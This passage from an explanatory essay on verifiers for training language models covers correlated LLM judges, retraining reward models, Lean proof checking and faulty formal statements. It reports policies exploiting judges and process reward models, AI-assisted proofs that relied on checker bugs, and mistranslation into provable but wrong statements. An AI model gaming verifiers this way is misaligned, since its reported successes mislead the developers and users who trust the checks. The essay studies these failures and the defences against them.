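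Language-model judges share many errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges provide about as much information as two independent votes. An error correlation of 0.44 between every pair of judges would produce this result, and at that correlation even a hundred judges would be worth fewer than 2.3 independent votes. Gupta and Joshi also describe two methods for combining judges that account for these correlations. One beat majority voting on most benchmarks, and the other closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Neither has been used in a reinforcement learning run.

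### Retraining the verifier during training

An ensemble trained once still knows nothing about the answers a policy will write later. A developer can instead collect new labels on the policy's current answers and retrain the verifier. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by splitting a run into k equal stages, each with a fresh reward model. If a and b stay the same and the values of d add up across the stages, then

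gain in gold reward = d × (a − b × ln d + b × ln k)

For a fixed total distance d, retraining adds b × d × ln k, so the first few rounds help most. The formula also implies that the peak is k times as far out and k times as high, since the policy repeats its first climb k times. The peak can't keep rising this way indefinitely, because a policy that has already improved has less left to gain. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the stages become too short, and they left testing it to later work. Even in theory, retraining doesn't remove the regressional effect, which is part of the coefficient a.

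PRIME, a training method from 2025, updates a reward model for individual reasoning steps as the policy changes. As noted earlier, a reward model left unchanged became less accurate during training. The updates need correct labels, which PRIME gets by matching final answers exactly. According to Gupta and Joshi, the PRIME paper calls this matching unhackable. Retraining can therefore keep a learned verifier close to its source of labels, but it doesn't fix errors in that source.

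A narrower kind of retraining targets known exploits. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers searched for short strings that a judge would accept as answers, then fine-tuned the judge to reject them. Over ten training runs, false positives fell from an average of 655 to 42. The fine-tuning also prevented all eight of the collapses that false positives had caused on two datasets. A new search still found strings that the improved judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. The policy had apparently not found these strings, so the repair might not work against a policy that searched harder.

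Developers can also use a weak verifier less often. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a small policy learned to exploit the process reward model whose scores it was trained on, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71% to 31%. Using the same reward model only when every answer in a group had failed prevented the exploitation. Egashira and colleagues likewise reduced the policy's dependence on a flawed checker by occasionally using a perfect one.

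Few such defences have been tested while a policy is being trained. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested one against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, and each covered a single task or a few models.

### Checkers that accept only valid proofs

In mathematics, a developer can sometimes avoid false positives almost entirely. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and its core program, the kernel, checks whether a proof establishes its statement. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

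A checker is sound if it never accepts an invalid proof. Its false positive rate is then zero for every generator, so its precision is 100% even if only one attempt in a billion is valid. Because there are no false positives, best-of-n can't select them and training can't reinforce them. A longer search therefore doesn't make an accepted proof less trustworthy.

Real checkers are software and can have bugs. Lean (2026) describes a kernel bug, fixed in July 2026, that could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement. According to an account quoted in skybrian's discussion page, *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the bug came to light after someone published an invalid, AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. The disproof exploited the bug. The developers released a fix within an hour of the formal report. A separately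 written checker did not have the same bug, but it had a different one, and a single proof could exploit both.

Bugs in the code around the kernel matter too. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let a command report success without an ordinary kernel check. At least three proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained with reinforcement learning, relied on it. Lean's developers have since fixed that bug too. Such a bug has a definite cause, unlike a judge's vague preference for confident answers, and fixing it prevents every later policy from exploiting it.

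### When the formal statement is wrong

A sound checker doesn't establish that the formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, stating that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ makes the statement false. Similarly, subtracting 3 from 2 in Lean's natural numbers gives 0, as does dividing by zero.

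Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean problem sets, about 10,000 problems including duplicates. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, and a program could prove that 398 of them identified real errors. Half of the 398 came from one benchmark that declared statements as axioms, which a prover can cite without proving them.

Such faults can lower or raise a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues picked 20 problems whose formal statements were impossible to prove. Two provers solved none of them, but after the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Statements that are too weak raise the score instead. An AI system called Aristotle solved a formal version of a Paul Erdős problem that was easier than the one he had meant, and nobody noticed the mistake until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

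The kernel stays equally reliable when a prover searches harder, but the search does find statements that are too easy. Suppose a developer formalizes 1,000 open problems and accidentally makes 20 of them trivial. A prover that solves those 20 and 1% of the rest returns about 30 valid proofs, and two-thirds of them prove a trivial statement instead of the intended problem. If a better prover solves the same 20 and half of the rest, the share of such proofs falls to 4%. If the statements are fixed in advance, this error therefore becomes less serious as the prover improves, whereas an exploitable error in a judge can become more serious.

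OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026 shows how easily a reader can misunderstand what Lean has checked. One paper gives a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. Its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which is an impressive result but not the conjecture itself. Xena reports that for about 38 of 290 results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, and the main theorems may well be right. But a reader who took "checked in Lean" to apply to the whole paper would wrongly believe that Lean had checked its main theorem.

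Programs have the same problem. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) examined formal specifications for programming tasks, and 21 of the 80 faulty ones were based on a misinterpretation of the task. Another specification, for swapping the case of letters, required only that each output letter have the opposite case from the corresponding input letter, so a program that turned "cat" into "DOG" would provably satisfy it.

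Specifications that are too strict are easy to detect. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for verified software, accepts a machine-checked proof that no program can satisfy a specification, or that the reference program fails it. Such proofs would not catch the specification that allows "DOG", because correct programs satisfy it too. Finding a specification that is too loose requires comparing it with the original task. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave that job to GPT-5.2, it found 91% of the errors in a test set, but only 24% of its warnings were correct.

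A person can often do better, because the statement is usually much shorter than the proof. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, while the theorem fits on one. But a recent formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a landmark theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, according to Xena. The best evidence so far that those definitions are right is that the theorem follows from them, since a wrong definition would probably have made it false.

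The protection is weaker if the system being optimized also writes the formal statement. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out that an AI can change the meaning of a text while translating it, so that Lean accepts the result. They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. One of their examples is OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The Lean proof does not follow the written one, though this casts no doubt on the theorem if its formal statement is right. But a policy rewarded for any translation it can prove can learn to produce provable mistranslations, which are false positives.

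One experiment suggests that imperfect translation can be good enough for training. Gupta and Joshi's method automatically translates a policy's most common answer into Lean and rewards that answer only if a proof succeeds. About 15% of the answers with successful proofs were wrong. Yet policies trained this way did about as well as policies trained on the true answers, with average scores of 35.40 and 35.56 across nine benchmarks in one comparison.
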